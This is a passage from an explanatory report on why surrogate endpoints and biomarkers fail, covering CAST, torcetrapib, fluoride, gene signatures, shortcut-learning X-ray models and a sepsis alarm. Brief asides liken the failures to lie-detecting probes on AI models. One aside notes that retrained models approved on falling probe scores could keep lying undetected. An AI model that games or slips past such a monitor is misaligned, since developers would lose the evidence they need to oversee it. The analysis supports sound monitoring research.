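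Schultzberg, who works at Spotify, proves that the patient-level and trial-level conditions are logically independent. In his first construction, every product change raises the score by either 1 or 2 points. Within each change, users' results depend on the change only through the score, so all of Prentice's conditions hold. But a higher score helps users in half of the changes and hurts them in the other half. The size of the increase doesn't indicate which, so a team that sees a gain of 2 points still has a 50% chance of having made the product worse.

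In the second construction, each change has exactly the same effect on the score as on users' results, so the score is a perfect guide to which changes to release. But the score is a noisy measurement for any one user, so if two users have the same score, the one with the better version of the product will still tend to have the better result. The fourth condition therefore fails in every trial.

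Only the trial-level relationship matters to a team deciding what to release, and a company can estimate it from past changes that it both scored and tested on users. Noise makes the relationship look weaker than it is. In Schultzberg's example of a customer support agent, a true R² of 0.6 would appear as 0.24, and he corrects for this by subtracting the known measurement error. Pooling different kinds of change can make the relationship look stronger. He constructs two classes of change that each have an R² of 0 but have an R² of 0.81 when combined, because one class is better on both measures.

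The estimated relationship gives the support team a rule for new changes. If the company accepts a 10% risk of releasing a change that doesn't help users, the team should release changes that raise the score by at least 2.94 percentage points, drop those that lower it by more than 3.02, and test everything in between. The 2.94-point threshold corresponds to what medical statisticians call the surrogate threshold effect, the smallest effect on the surrogate from which they can infer an effect on the true endpoint.

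Suppose a biased judge recognises 90% of good answers from the old version but only 87% from the new one, perhaps because the new style is less familiar. A real improvement of 2 points can then appear as a loss of 0.25 points. Adding more test tasks would make the estimate more precise but wouldn't remove the bias.

Schultzberg also applied the method to 183 headline changes that the website Upworthy had tested on its readers. A language model rated how clearly each headline told readers what they would get, and the true endpoint was how often people clicked. Both measurements were fairly precise, but the R² after correction was only 0.023. The threshold for releasing a change was 134 points on a scale where the largest possible gain is 100, so under the rule every headline went to an A/B test. The weak link is not very surprising, since a clear headline doesn't necessarily tempt people to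 click. Still, the example shows that the rule can prevent a precise but uninformative score from replacing the A/B test.

Once a company starts using such a rule, it runs A/B tests only on changes with middling scores. Changes with high scores go straight to users, and nobody measures whether they helped. If high scores stop predicting better results, the remaining tests can look the same as before. The most important result for monitoring is Schultzberg's proof that no analysis of those tests alone can rule this out. A developer who approved retrained models because a lie probe's scores had fallen, and stopped checking for lies in other ways, would likewise lose the evidence needed to tell whether lower scores still meant less lying.

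Schultzberg's remedy is to run the A/B test anyway on a random sample of the high-scoring changes, so that the audited changes are representative of those that skip the test. In a simulation, he let the relationship break partway through, so that very large gains in the true score were now associated with worse results for users. Without audits, 31% of the released changes failed to help users, against a promised maximum of 10%, and a monitor of the ordinary A/B tests detected the break in only 1.7% of runs. When 40% of the changes due for release were audited, the same kind of monitor detected it in 96% of runs, typically after three or four rounds of 150 proposed changes each. The audits don't delay a release, because the A/B test runs alongside it, with a small share of users kept on the old version. A lower audit rate would also work eventually, but more harmful changes would reach users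 first, and Schultzberg leaves open how a company should choose the rate.

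## Why did surrogate endpoints with good biological explanations fail?

The arrhythmia drug in the invented example had real counterparts, encainide and flecainide, and doctors had good reasons to expect both to save lives. *How to Assess the Epistemic Wrongness of Sponsorship Bias* explains that a heart attack often damages the heart's muscle and electrical system. The damaged heart may then produce extra beats, contracting before it has filled with blood. These beats can turn into ventricular fibrillation, a chaotic rhythm in which the heart stops pumping. Heart attack survivors with extra beats were more likely to die suddenly, and the drugs suppressed these beats, but nobody had yet tested whether that prevented deaths.

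### Fewer extra beats, more deaths

The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial (CAST), which began in 1987, enrolled people who had recently had a heart attack and had at least six extra beats an hour but few or no symptoms. The researchers first gave every patient one or more of three drugs, then randomly assigned only the responders to an active drug or a placebo. According to 2 Minute Medicine, a medical news site, responding meant that a drug suppressed 80–90% of the arrhythmia. By March 1989, 75% of the 2,309 patients had responded and been randomised. This design favoured the theory, because it tested the drugs only in patients whose marker was known to improve with treatment.

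The trial's *Preliminary report* (1989) found that after an average of ten months, 56 of the 730 patients taking encainide or flecainide had died (7.7%), compared with 22 of the 725 taking a placebo (3.0%). That is about one extra death for every 22 people treated. The drugs increased the events they were supposed to prevent, with 33 arrhythmic deaths and cardiac arrests compared with 9 in the placebo group. The researchers stopped giving both drugs and continued with the third, moricizine, in a second trial. *Wide Spectrum of Flecainide Toxicity* notes that this trial also ended early, in 1992, because of excess deaths.

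In the final results for encainide and flecainide, nonfatal heart attacks and nonfatal arrhythmias were about equally common in the two groups, but patients on the drugs were more likely to die of heart problems. These deaths included some from shock after a new heart attack as well as some from arrhythmia. The drugs may therefore have made damaged hearts less able to survive a new heart attack or arrhythmia. The theory had missed this possibility, and counting extra beats wouldn't reveal it. The investigators said that the mechanism was unknown.

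Safety data from 1980 and 1985 had already linked flecainide to new arrhythmias, especially in people with heart disease. Biological knowledge therefore gave reasons for both hope and concern, but the marker reflected only the reasons for hope. This complicates the usual lesson of CAST, which the philosopher Jeremy Howick presents as a case where statistical evidence proved superior to mechanistic evidence. Bennett Holman replies that the drug industry's financial interests distorted the case too much for it to settle which kind of evidence is better.

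CAST also doesn't show that extra beats are harmless, because the drugs may have caused harm by another route, as in the invented example. Nor does it show that the drugs are equally dangerous in every heart disease, since a surrogate's failure can be as hard to extrapolate from as its success. *Flecainide in Structural Heart Disease*, a 2026 review, argues that doctors have applied the result to many conditions the trial never studied.

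### Torcetrapib and HDL cholesterol

HDL particles pick up cholesterol from tissues, including artery walls, and carry it to the liver. People with more HDL cholesterol have fewer heart attacks, and low HDL still predicts heart trouble in patients whose LDL, the harmful kind of cholesterol, is under control. This led to the theory, described in NEJM Clinician, that raising HDL should prevent heart attacks in such patients. The drug torcetrapib raises HDL by blocking CETP, a protein that moves cholesterol out of HDL particles.

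The ILLUMINATE trial tested torcetrapib on 15,067 people with cardiovascular disease or diabetes. All took atorvastatin, a standard drug for lowering LDL, and half also took torcetrapib. The researchers planned to follow patients for an average of 4.5 years, but NEJM Clinician reports that they stopped after a median of 550 days. After a year, both markers had improved in the torcetrapib group, with HDL cholesterol up 72% and LDL down 25%. But the rate of major cardiovascular events was 25% higher than with atorvastatin alone (95% confidence interval 9% to 44%), and the death rate was 58% higher (14% to 119%).

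Torcetrapib also raised systolic blood pressure by 5.4 mm Hg on average, which could have explained the deaths, but the American College of Cardiology's *ILLUMINATE Presented at AHA 2007* (2010) reports that patients with larger rises had lower mortality. Aldosterone is another possible cause. Torcetrapib raised levels of this hormone, which makes the kidneys retain salt and lose potassium, and deaths were more common among treated patients whose potassium fell more than average. The investigators found this pattern only by searching the data afterwards, and they couldn't rule out that blocking CETP was itself harmful.

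A side effect could explain the extra deaths even if the theory about HDL was right. But in an editorial on the trial, Daniel Rader noted that imaging studies had found no effect of torcetrapib on the progression of atherosclerosis, the build-up of fatty deposits in the arteries. If raising HDL helped arteries as much as people had hoped, those studies should probably have shown some benefit.

### Testing the explanation with genes

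Researchers can also test the theory without a drug, using a genetic method called Mendelian randomisation. Some people inherit a gene variant that raises HDL cholesterol from birth. Variants are inherited roughly at random, so carriers shouldn't differ systematically from other people in diet, exercise or income. If HDL cholesterol protects the heart, carriers should have fewer heart attacks.

Voight and colleagues applied it to a variant of the gene LIPG that about 2.6% of people carry. According to *Dysfunctional High-Density Lipoprotein*, the variant raises HDL cholesterol by about 0.29 standard deviations without affecting LDL. In observational studies, each standard deviation of extra HDL cholesterol multiplied the odds of a heart attack by 0.62, so the variant should have multiplied them by

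0.62^0.29 ≈ 0.87

The commentary *CANHEART* reports that the actual figure was 0.99 (confidence interval 0.88 to 1.11). The team also combined several variants into a genetic score for HDL. A one-standard-deviation increase in HDL due to this score multiplied the odds of a heart attack by 0.93 (0.68 to 1.26), whereas the same increase in LDL due to a genetic score multiplied them by 2.13 (1.69 to 2.69). These results seemed to show clearly that LDL causes heart attacks and that HDL cholesterol merely accompanies good health.

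The LIPG result did not replicate. *Lipid and metabolic syndrome traits in coronary artery disease* repeated the test with 122,733 cases of coronary artery disease, about six times as many as the earlier study. The variant multiplied the odds of disease by 0.90 (0.86 to 0.95), close to what the HDL theory had predicted. The earlier study's interval had included 0.90, so that study was too small to rule out a useful effect.

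This doesn't make HDL cholesterol a good surrogate. The variant weakens an enzyme that removes phospholipids (a kind of fat) from HDL particles, and losing phospholipids may make the particles worse at picking up cholesterol. Carriers may therefore benefit from HDL particles that work better rather than from higher HDL cholesterol. If so, a drug could raise HDL cholesterol without reproducing the benefit. The genetic score is also still evidence against the original theory. Its interval is wide but excludes the observational estimate of 0.62, so HDL cholesterol probably protects much less than that estimate suggested.

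More recently, a surrogate endpoint failed despite genetic support. Lipoprotein(a), or Lp(a), is a cholesterol-carrying particle similar to LDL, and human genetics has long supported the view that it causes cardiovascular disease. The American Heart Association's *Lp(a) HORIZON trial* (2026) reported results in November from more than 8,300 adults with cardiovascular disease and high Lp(a). The drug pelacarsen lowered Lp(a) by an average of 78% but did not significantly reduce cardiovascular events.

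Kausik Ray, who has led several trials of cholesterol drugs, discussed the result with Campbell (2026) in *Lp(a)HORIZON, Oral PCSK9s, and 2027 Lipid Trials*. He still thinks Lp(a) causes disease, but is less sure that lowering it will prevent events in patients like these. He suggests that Lp(a) may make arterial deposits less stable without making them larger, or that patients with advanced disease may need longer treatment. The genetic evidence may also differ from the trial result because people who inherit low Lp(a) have it for life, while the patients in the trial already had heart disease and their doctors were already treating their other risk factors.

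### Denser bones and more fractures

Osteoporosis reduces the amount of bone and makes fractures more likely. Fluoride increases bone density in the spine, and Kleerekoper, who ran one of the trials, wrote that a reduction in spinal fractures "would be expected". Doctors had used fluoride to treat osteoporosis for over 30 years, according to Cochrane, which reviews medical evidence.

The National Academies' *Fluoride Exposure and Risk of Bone Fracture* describes two placebo-controlled trials of 75 mg of sodium fluoride a day. The larger one, at the Mayo Clinic, followed 202 postmenopausal women who already had osteoporosis and spinal fractures. All of them also took calcium. Over four years, these were the results:

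| | Fluoride | Placebo |
|---|---|---|
| Change in spinal bone density, compared with placebo | +35% | – |
| Change in density at the top of the thigh bone, compared with placebo | +10% to +12% | – |
| Change in density in the shaft of a forearm bone, compared with placebo | −4% | – |
| New spinal fractures | 163 | 136 |
| New fractures elsewhere | 72 | 24 |

The difference in spinal fractures could have been due to chance, but the threefold difference elsewhere was statistically significant. Fluoride had added spongy bone, which makes up most of the spine, while reducing the compact bone that forms the shafts of the limbs. The new bone may also have been weaker than normal bone. A density scan measures the amount of mineral in a bone but not how well the bone resists breaking, so scans could show a 35% gain in spinal density even though the spine was no less likely to fracture.

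*Fluoride for the Treatment of Postmenopausal Osteoporotic Fractures* (Haguenauer, Welch and Shea, 2000) pooled 11 trials with 1,429 participants and found similar results. After four years, fluoride had raised spinal density by 16% but had no clear effect on spinal fractures (relative risk 0.90, from 0.71 to 1.14). It increased the risk of other fractures (relative risk 1.85, from 1.36 to 2.50), especially at high doses and in tablets that didn't release the fluoride slowly.

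According to the Institute for Progress' *Proxy Praxis* (2025), the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) nonetheless qualified bone density as a surrogate for osteoporosis trials in December 2025, after a project that began in 2013. The FDA requires trial-level evidence from many randomised studies for this qualification. This evidence covers only the kinds of drug in those studies, so it can't guarantee that a new kind will build normal bone.

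### A marker on the causal path

In cryptococcal meningitis, a fungus infects the membranes around the brain, usually in people with advanced HIV. Doctors can measure how fast the fungus disappears from the fluid around the brain and spinal cord, a rate called early fungicidal activity. Because the fungus causes the disease, this marker seems to have a much more secure explanation than HDL cholesterol does. *Early Fungicidal Activity as a Candidate Surrogate Endpoint for All-Cause Mortality* (Montezuma-Rusca, Powers and colleagues, 2016) accepts that the marker is on the causal path but concludes that there is not enough evidence to use it in place of deaths.

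The review covered 27 randomised trials with 2,854 patients. On average, 27% of patients had died by ten weeks, and the tested treatments had no significant overall effect on deaths. Groups of patients whose fungus cleared faster had fewer deaths at ten weeks (P = 0.04), but the relationship at two weeks was not significant. By contrast, treatments that sped up clearance more also reduced deaths more at two weeks (P = 0.03), but this relationship was not significant at ten weeks.

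The researchers think the two-week result is probably misleading, because the treatments had no overall effect on deaths. That argument isn't decisive, since some treatments may have helped and others harmed, averaging out to zero. The bigger problem is that only six trials contributed to this comparison. At ten weeks, their estimates imply that a treatment that speeds up clearance by a quarter of the average rate could lower mortality by as much as 21 percentage points or raise it by as much as 11, a range too wide to show whether the marker is excellent or useless.

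Researchers relied on the marker anyway, and it was one of the reasons for a recommendation to suspend a trial of the steroid dexamethasone. The review covers few recent trials, so later evidence may have been better, but the causal explanation alone could not settle the question.

### What the explanations left out

*Surrogate end points in clinical trials* (Fleming and DeMets, 1996) distinguishes four ways a surrogate can mislead. University of Washington teaching slides reproduce the paper's diagrams.

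- *The marker is not on the path from the disease to the outcome.* Changing it then achieves nothing. HDL cholesterol may be an example.
- *The disease harms patients through several paths, and the treatment affects only the one that includes the marker.* A drug could clear the fungus from a patient with meningitis who then dies of another infection that HIV has made possible.
- *The treatment helps through a path that bypasses the marker.* Researchers could then abandon a useful drug because the marker didn't improve.
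- *The treatment has effects of its own, outside the disease process.* Torcetrapib's effect on aldosterone fits this description, and so, probably, does whatever made the drugs in CAST lethal.

These categories overlap. Torcetrapib may have failed both because HDL cholesterol was the wrong target and because the drug was harmful. Fluoride doesn't fit neatly into any category, since bone density does affect strength, but the drug also changed the quality of the bone and where the body deposited bone. It is too early to classify pelacarsen.

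Most of these explanations described how the disease harms patients but covered much less of what else the drug would do, and a trial's outcome depends on both. An explanation of the disease can be entirely correct and still leave out a drug effect that kills patients. The fourth Prentice condition, that the treatment affects the outcome only through the surrogate, is hard to justify on biological grounds because doing so requires knowing every other important effect of the treatment.

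### What the successful surrogates had

Blood pressure, LDL cholesterol and HIV viral load (the amount of virus in the blood) are successful surrogate endpoints with good biological explanations. The markers that failed had good explanations too, so having one doesn't distinguish the two groups. Only the successful markers had evidence that changing them through treatment changed patients' outcomes.

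LDL is the clearest case. Ray says that lowering it by five different pathways has reduced cardiovascular disease, by about 22% for each reduction of 38 mg/dL. One drug might prevent heart attacks through some effect unrelated to LDL. But drugs that work differently tend to have different side effects, so it would be a strange coincidence if five kinds of treatment all did this, each roughly in proportion to how much it lowered LDL. The trials therefore support both the use of LDL as a surrogate and the explanation that LDL causes the disease.

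They also allow predictions about new drugs. Inclisiran lowers LDL by reducing PCSK9, a protein that limits how much LDL the liver can remove from the blood. In early November 2026, Ray expected it to prevent cardiovascular events because other drugs that act on PCSK9 already had. Later that month, 2 Minute Medicine's *Inclisiran reduced major adverse cardiovascular events in topline phase 3 ORION-4 results* (2026) reported that it had. Regulators used the same reasoning in July 2026 when they approved enlicitide, a pill that blocks PCSK9 and lowers LDL by more than half, before any trial had shown its effect on heart attacks.

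But torcetrapib lowered LDL as well. The patients in ILLUMINATE started with LDL below 100 mg/dL, so a 25% reduction was less than 25 mg/dL. By Ray's rule, this should have prevented up to about 15% of cardiovascular events, but events rose by 25%. Even LDL, one of the best surrogates in medicine, was misleading for a drug with a serious harm of its own. Other drugs that block CETP are now back in development, this time mainly to lower LDL. *CETP inhibition may fill treatment gaps for patients with uncontrolled LDL* (Buzby, 2025) reports a cardiologist's case for using them in high-risk patients who can't reach their LDL targets. Evidence that lowering LDL generally helps is a good reason for optimism about these drugs, but only trials that count heart attacks and deaths can show whether they cause the same harm as torcetrapib.

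The FDA accepts blood pressure as a fully validated surrogate for preventing strokes. In principle, this status requires trial-level evidence. The agency also has a lower standard, "reasonably likely" to predict benefit, which a marker can meet on strong mechanistic or clinical evidence, but companies that win approval on that basis must run further trials to confirm the benefit.

HIV viral load and early fungicidal activity are especially useful to compare because both measure the organism that causes the disease. Combinations of HIV drugs greatly reduced deaths where patients could get them, and researchers have analysed viral load across many trials. The meningitis trials offered much less opportunity to validate a marker, because the treatments differed little in how many lives they saved. A surrogate can lack trial-level support because it predicts outcomes poorly, or because existing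 treatments differ too little in their effects to test it.

### Are the famous failures typical?

Textbooks repeat CAST and torcetrapib because the results were so shocking, so they are weak evidence of how often surrogates fail. They are also a biased sample, because companies rarely spend hundreds of millions of dollars on a drug to change a marker without a plausible account of why the marker matters. Almost every surrogate that reaches a large trial therefore has a biological explanation, whether or not it fails there. The failures show that a good explanation isn't enough, but not that markers with explanations do no better than markers without them.

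Wallach and colleagues' 2024 review, which the Institute for Progress summarises, covered 37 surrogates used in trials of treatments for chronic diseases other than cancer. For 22 of them, there was no published meta-analysis linking treatment effects on the surrogate to effects on patients. Only three of the other 15 had consistently strong associations. For cancer, the Federation of American Scientists' *Confirming Hope* cites a review of 15 validation studies by the FDA, only one of which found a strong correlation between the surrogate and overall survival.

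The 22 surrogates without a meta-analysis are untested in this respect, and some may be as good as LDL. Regulators often rely on them anyway. The FDA's public table lists over 200 surrogates that it has accepted or would accept, but doesn't rate the strength of the evidence for each. Officials have said they consider several kinds of evidence, including mechanistic evidence that a marker is on the causal path.

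In some cases, the FDA seems to have given a biological explanation more weight than trial results. Many researchers believe that clumps of the protein amyloid help cause Alzheimer's disease. The FDA approved aducanumab in 2021 because it reduced amyloid, although several large trials had already shown that clearing amyloid did not reliably slow mental decline. Three of the agency's advisers resigned in protest, and the manufacturer later withdrew the drug. In 2016, the FDA had approved a drug for Duchenne muscular dystrophy because it slightly increased dystrophin, the protein that patients lack, and it then approved three more drugs on the same basis. When the Federation of American Scientists wrote its memo, no completed study had confirmed that any of the four helped patients.

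None of these counts compares surrogates that have a strong mechanistic explanation with surrogates chosen only for their correlation with the outcome, so they can't show how much an explanation improves a surrogate's chances. A fair comparison would need large trials of treatments aimed at markers whose link to the outcome nobody could explain, and few companies would have a reason to run them.

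## Which biomarkers kept working in new patients and new diseases?

Doctors use biomarkers to recognise a disease or predict who will respond to a drug. Using a marker in patients unlike those in whom researchers found it is medicine's closest equivalent to running a detector on unfamiliar text. Some markers have worked in new patients without a causal explanation, while others have failed despite having a good one.

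### Random genes that predict survival

A gene expression signature is a set of genes whose activity in a tumour gives a score that predicts how the patient will fare. Many cancer researchers have used signatures to argue that a mechanism matters. For example, they would find genes that are especially active in stem cells, show that breast cancer patients whose tumours had high activity in those genes died sooner, and conclude that stem cells play a part in human breast cancer.

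*Most Random Gene Expression Signatures Are Significantly Associated with Breast Cancer Outcome* (Venet, Dumont and Detours, 2011) tested this argument with signatures unrelated to cancer. One came from a study of laughter after meals, another from the brains of mice that had lost fights, and a third from skin cells taken from different parts of the body. All three predicted survival in 295 breast cancer patients.

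The researchers then compared 47 published signatures, most of them meant to show that a mechanism was relevant, with random gene sets of the same size. By the usual statistical standard, 28 of the 47 predicted survival no better than random sets, and 11 did worse than the median random set. A mechanistic origin therefore did not make most of these signatures better predictors.

The main reason was cell division. Patients whose tumour cells divide quickly tend to do worse, and 58% of the genes measured correlated with an index of cell division. A large set of genes picks up such a signal even if each gene carries little of it. Suppose each gene has a correlation of r = 0.2 with the rate of cell division, and the rest of its variation is independent noise. The average of n genes then has a correlation of

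√(nr² / (1 + (n − 1)r²))

which is 0.54 for 10 genes and 0.90 for 100. Consistent with this, more than 90% of the random sets with over 100 genes significantly predicted survival.

The index is a correlational marker that generalised well. Venet and colleagues built it from 36 healthy tissues, without any information about cancer patients, by choosing the 131 genes whose activity most closely followed that of PCNA, a protein involved in copying DNA. Yet in the original patients and in a second group of nearly 400, the signatures that followed the index most closely were also the best predictors. The researchers stress that they have not shown that cell division drives the disease, but a doctor who only wants a prognosis doesn't need to know whether it does. The signal is informative mostly in tumours with oestrogen receptors.

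One reply, in *A Tumor initiating cell-enriched prognostic signature for HER2+:ERα− breast cancer*, is that the three absurd signatures were tested on only one group of patients, whereas a signature with a real biological basis should work in several. Testing on independent groups does help. When the team behind the reply used an algorithm to tune signatures to one group, the results looked spectacular in that group but were uninformative in others.

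But a marker can also pass this test for the wrong reason if every group shares the same background signal. *A multi-gene signature predicts outcome in patients with pancreatic ductal adenocarcinoma* reports a search through more than 5 million random signatures, of which 1,138 predicted outcomes in three separate groups of patients, though none did in a fourth. Researchers therefore need to compare a marker with random ones as well as test it in new patients, just as Al Zami and colleagues needed random directions to judge their lie detectors.

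### X-ray models that recognised the hospital

In *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia*, Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018) trained neural networks on chest X-rays from Mount Sinai Hospital in New York and the National Institutes of Health Clinical Center. A model trained on X-rays from both hospitals had an AUROC of 0.931 on new X-rays from those hospitals, but 0.815 on X-rays from a hospital network in Indiana.

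The score of 0.931 was misleading even for the original hospitals. About 34% of Mount Sinai's X-rays showed pneumonia, compared with 1% of the NIH's, so a rule that ignores the image and ranks every Mount Sinai patient above every NIH patient scores 0.861. The network scored 0.805 on Mount Sinai patients alone and 0.733 on NIH patients alone. Another network could tell which of the two hospitals an X-ray came from more than 99.9% of the time. The metal tokens that technicians place in the corner of the image were a strong clue, but most other parts of the image also revealed the hospital.

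To test whether the pneumonia detector relied on this, the researchers built five training sets, each with an overall pneumonia rate of 5%, and varied only how the cases were divided between the hospitals.

| Pneumonia rate in training, Mount Sinai | Pneumonia rate in training, NIH | AUROC at the same two hospitals | AUROC in Indiana |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9.9% | 0.1% | 0.899 | 0.641 |
| 9% | 1% | 0.860 | 0.650 |
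| 5% | 5% | 0.739 | 0.732 |
| 1% | 9% | 0.807 | 0.703 |
| 0.1% | 9.9% | 0.849 | 0.683 |

When the rates were equal, recognising the hospital no longer helped, and the network did about as well in Indiana as at home. (Indiana had only 39 cases of pneumonia, so each figure in the last column could be off by nearly 0.1.)

This repair required knowing what the shortcut was, but not how pneumonia changes an X-ray. The shortcut isn't always obvious. At Mount Sinai, a network could always tell portable X-rays taken on the wards from those taken in the emergency department, and pneumonia was more common on the wards. The researchers had to look through the images to discover that the departments used different makes of scanner, and that the hospital stored one department's images with the colours inverted.

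A detector that uses a shortcut can still be the best one available. The network trained on all the X-rays from both hospitals could use the shortcut, but it scored higher in Indiana than the balanced network or the networks trained on either hospital alone. Having more training X-rays probably helped, although Indiana had so few cases that the differences could be due to chance.

A cue can also carry over to every hospital and still be nearly useless. Zech and colleagues warn that a network trained to detect a collapsed lung might learn to recognise the chest tube that doctors insert to treat it. Because this treatment is common, the network could do well on tests in many hospitals. But it would miss the patients who need the diagnosis, those in an emergency department who don't have a tube yet.

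### A sepsis alarm that followed the doctors

A model that warns of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, also performed worse in new patients. Epic Systems, a medical software company, supplied the model to hundreds of American hospitals and reported an AUROC between 0.76 and 0.83. *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Otles and colleagues, 2021) tested it on 38,455 hospital stays at the University of Michigan and found an AUROC of 0.63. The model missed 67% of the patients with sepsis, even though it raised an alert in 18% of all stays. Only about one in eight of the patients it flagged had sepsis. *A Systematic Review and Meta-analysis of Externally Validated Epic Clinical Decision Support* pooled three outside studies of the model and found an AUROC of 0.65.

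The University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed* attributes the gap to how sepsis was labelled. Epic counted a case as sepsis if the hospital billed for it, and dated its onset to when a clinician intervened, for example by ordering antibiotics. The model also used antibiotics as a predictor, so it could score well by detecting that a doctor already suspected sepsis. The Michigan team used a clinical definition and excluded alerts that came after a clinician had intervened. Much of the drop in accuracy may therefore come from a stricter and more useful test rather than from different patients. Karandeep Singh, one of the researchers, said Epic's analysis wasn't wrong, but that its definition of sepsis wasn't the one that matters to patients.

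In 2022, Epic released a new version that addressed these problems and let each hospital adjust the model using its own records. Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026), in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, followed 227,091 hospital visits in four health systems. The new model's AUROC ranged from 0.82 to 0.92, compared with 0.65 to 0.84 for the old one. This correlational detector improved a lot without any new account of how sepsis develops.

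All four health systems had adjusted the model first, so the study doesn't show how well it would transfer without local data. The threshold that caught 60% of cases was a score of 14 in one system and 37 in another, so copying it from one to the other would have worked badly. At those thresholds, 74% to 87% of alerts were false. Measured performance also depends on how predictions are counted. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* reports an AUROC of 0.86 for the new model when each hospital stay counts once, but 0.62 when each updated prediction counts separately.

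### Choosing predictors by causal structure

Could causal knowledge have prevented these failures? *Scoping review of methodology for aiding generalisability and transportability of clinical prediction models* (Ploddi, Sperrin and colleagues, 2024) found 18 papers on how to build models that transfer well from the start. Some recommend using only causes of the outcome as predictors, for the same reason as the invariance argument described earlier. This suits prognosis, such as predicting heart disease from smoking and family history, but not diagnosis, which relies on effects of the disease, such as shadows on an X-ray.

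Another approach is to draw a diagram of causes and effects, mark the variables that depend on local practice, such as which patients receive statins, and build a model that doesn't rely on them. A hospital's watermark on its X-rays is easy to handle this way, but the inverted colours at Mount Sinai would have been hard, because researchers can't put a variable in the diagram before they notice it.

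All these methods assume that the diagram is correct, which Ploddi and colleagues call a strong assumption. They add that the methods are rarely used and that researchers still need to compare them on simulated and real data. Nastl and Hardt found that causal features transferred no better than the full set in their experiments, which is another reason for caution. A true cause can also become a poor predictor if the new hospital measures it differently.

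The alternative, training on more varied data, has had only partial success. In one reviewed study, researchers combined models from several healthcare databases and tested the combination on a database they had left out. It ranked patients better, but its estimates of their actual risk were still poor.

### A gene fusion that predicts response in 17 kinds of tumour

Some of medicine's most successful markers for choosing a treatment rest on a causal explanation. The NTRK genes encode TRK proteins, which can signal cells to grow. In a few tumours, part of an NTRK gene has fused with another gene, producing a protein that signals constantly. The drug larotrectinib blocks TRK proteins, so if the fused protein keeps the tumour growing, the drug should work wherever in the body the tumour began.

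*Efficacy of Larotrectinib in TRK Fusion-Positive Cancers in Adults and Children* reports a test of this prediction in 55 patients, aged from 4 months to 76 years, with 17 kinds of tumour. The tumours shrank substantially or disappeared in 75% of patients. According to *Research progress of small molecule targeted drugs for non-small cell lung cancer*, the figure in a later pooled analysis of 153 patients was 79%.

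The biomarker had to specify the type of alteration as well as the gene. An early trial also admitted patients without fusions, including some with other mutations in NTRK genes or extra copies of them. *Canadian Consensus for Biomarker Testing and Treatment of TRK Fusion Cancer* reports that the drug was active only in patients with fusions.

### The same mutation in two cancers

BRAF V600E seemed to be a marker of the same sort. BRAF is a protein in the MAPK pathway, a chain that passes growth signals from the surface of a cell to its interior:

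EGFR → RAS → BRAF or CRAF → MEK → ERK

The V600E mutation leaves BRAF permanently switched on, and drugs such as vemurafenib block the mutant protein. The oncologist Ryan Corcoran writes in *Collaboration in Cancer Drug Trials, 2012 Chabner Colloquium* that about 60% to 80% of patients with BRAF-mutant melanoma respond to such drugs, compared with only about 5% of patients with BRAF-mutant colorectal cancer. *Targeting BRAF and RAS in Colorectal Cancer* describes a trial in several cancers other than melanoma, which found a response rate of 42% in lung cancer and no clinical activity in colorectal cancer.

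The reason was a feedback loop, which *Recent and Future Strategies to Overcome Resistance to Targeted Therapies and Immunotherapies* sets out:

1. Before treatment, mutant BRAF keeps ERK highly active. Active ERK restrains the earlier part of the chain, including RAS.
2. The drug blocks mutant BRAF, and ERK activity falls.
3. With less active ERK to restrain it, RAS becomes more active. The signal comes mainly from EGFR, a receptor on the cell surface that is more active in colorectal cancer than in melanoma.
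4. RAS makes RAF proteins, including CRAF, join in pairs that the drug does not block.
5. These pairs switch ERK back on, and the cells keep dividing. In laboratory cells, ERK activity had recovered after 24 hours.

In *Unresponsiveness of colon cancer to BRAF(V600E) inhibition through feedback activation of EGFR*, Prahallad, Sun and colleagues (2012) found EGFR's role by suppressing the genes for many signalling proteins in cancer cells and checking which suppressions made vemurafenib work better. EGFR stood out. They then tested the explanation in the other direction by adding EGFR to melanoma cells, which normally have little of it, and the cells became resistant to the drug.

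These results suggested treating colorectal cancer with a BRAF inhibitor and an EGFR inhibitor together. Such combinations have worked better in patients than BRAF inhibitors alone. *Effective MAPK Inhibition is critical for therapeutic responses in colorectal cancer* (Ahronian and Corcoran, 2015) adds that tumours can become resistant to the combinations too, and that the first known resistance mechanisms all reactivate the same pathway. The explanation therefore predicted how to fix the original failure and where the next ones would occur.

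For BRAF, it is broadly true that knowing the mechanism couldn't prevent the marker from failing but made the failure possible to explain and repair. However, the explanation that led to the repair was not the one that had justified trying the drug. The original explanation, that mutant BRAF drives the tumour, was correct but incomplete, and researchers discovered the feedback loop only because the drug had failed. Before the trials, the case for using BRAF V600E as a marker in colorectal cancer looked about as strong as the case for NTRK fusions, and researchers needed results from patients to distinguish them.

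Researchers also explained and repaired the failures of the X-ray and sepsis models without learning anything new about pneumonia or sepsis. They needed to understand how hospitals had produced the data and to get better labels or a more balanced training set. The BRAF researchers could develop and test their repair on cells in a laboratory before trying it on patients. Someone with only the trial results could have written a rule that BRAF V600E predicts a response except in colorectal cancer. This rule fits the data just as well, but it doesn't help researchers find a better treatment or decide what to check in the next kind of cancer.

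### How complete does an explanation have to be?

Jeremy Howick cites the CAST trial against relying on mechanisms, but *Evaluating the UK House of Commons Science and Technology Committee’s position* quotes his view that mechanistic reasoning "can provide strong evidence in certain well-defined cases". Howick, Paul Glasziou and Jeffrey Aronson set two conditions for such reasoning. There must be no important gaps in what is known about the chain from treatment to patient outcome, and the reasoning must take into account that mechanisms are complex and don't always produce the same effect.

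The original argument for BRAF inhibitors in colorectal cancer met neither condition, because it left out a feedback loop that behaves differently in different tissues. This was much harder to see before the trials. The conditions are therefore more useful for identifying weak arguments than for confirming strong ones, since an explanation with a missing step can look complete to everyone who believes it.

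Philosophers also disagree about whether mechanisms can justify applying a result to new patients. Evidence-based medicine has traditionally given mechanisms little role beyond this one, and critics have challenged even that. Federica Russo and Jon Williamson argue that scientists need both statistical evidence and evidence of a mechanism to establish a causal claim. *Reinforced reasoning in medicine* discusses the more modest position that some mechanistic reasoning provides some evidence that a treatment works, partly because it helps researchers choose treatments with a good chance of success. The BRAF case fits this position well, since the feedback loop was a good reason to test the combination and the trials showed that it helped.

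### An Alzheimer's marker found inside an AI model

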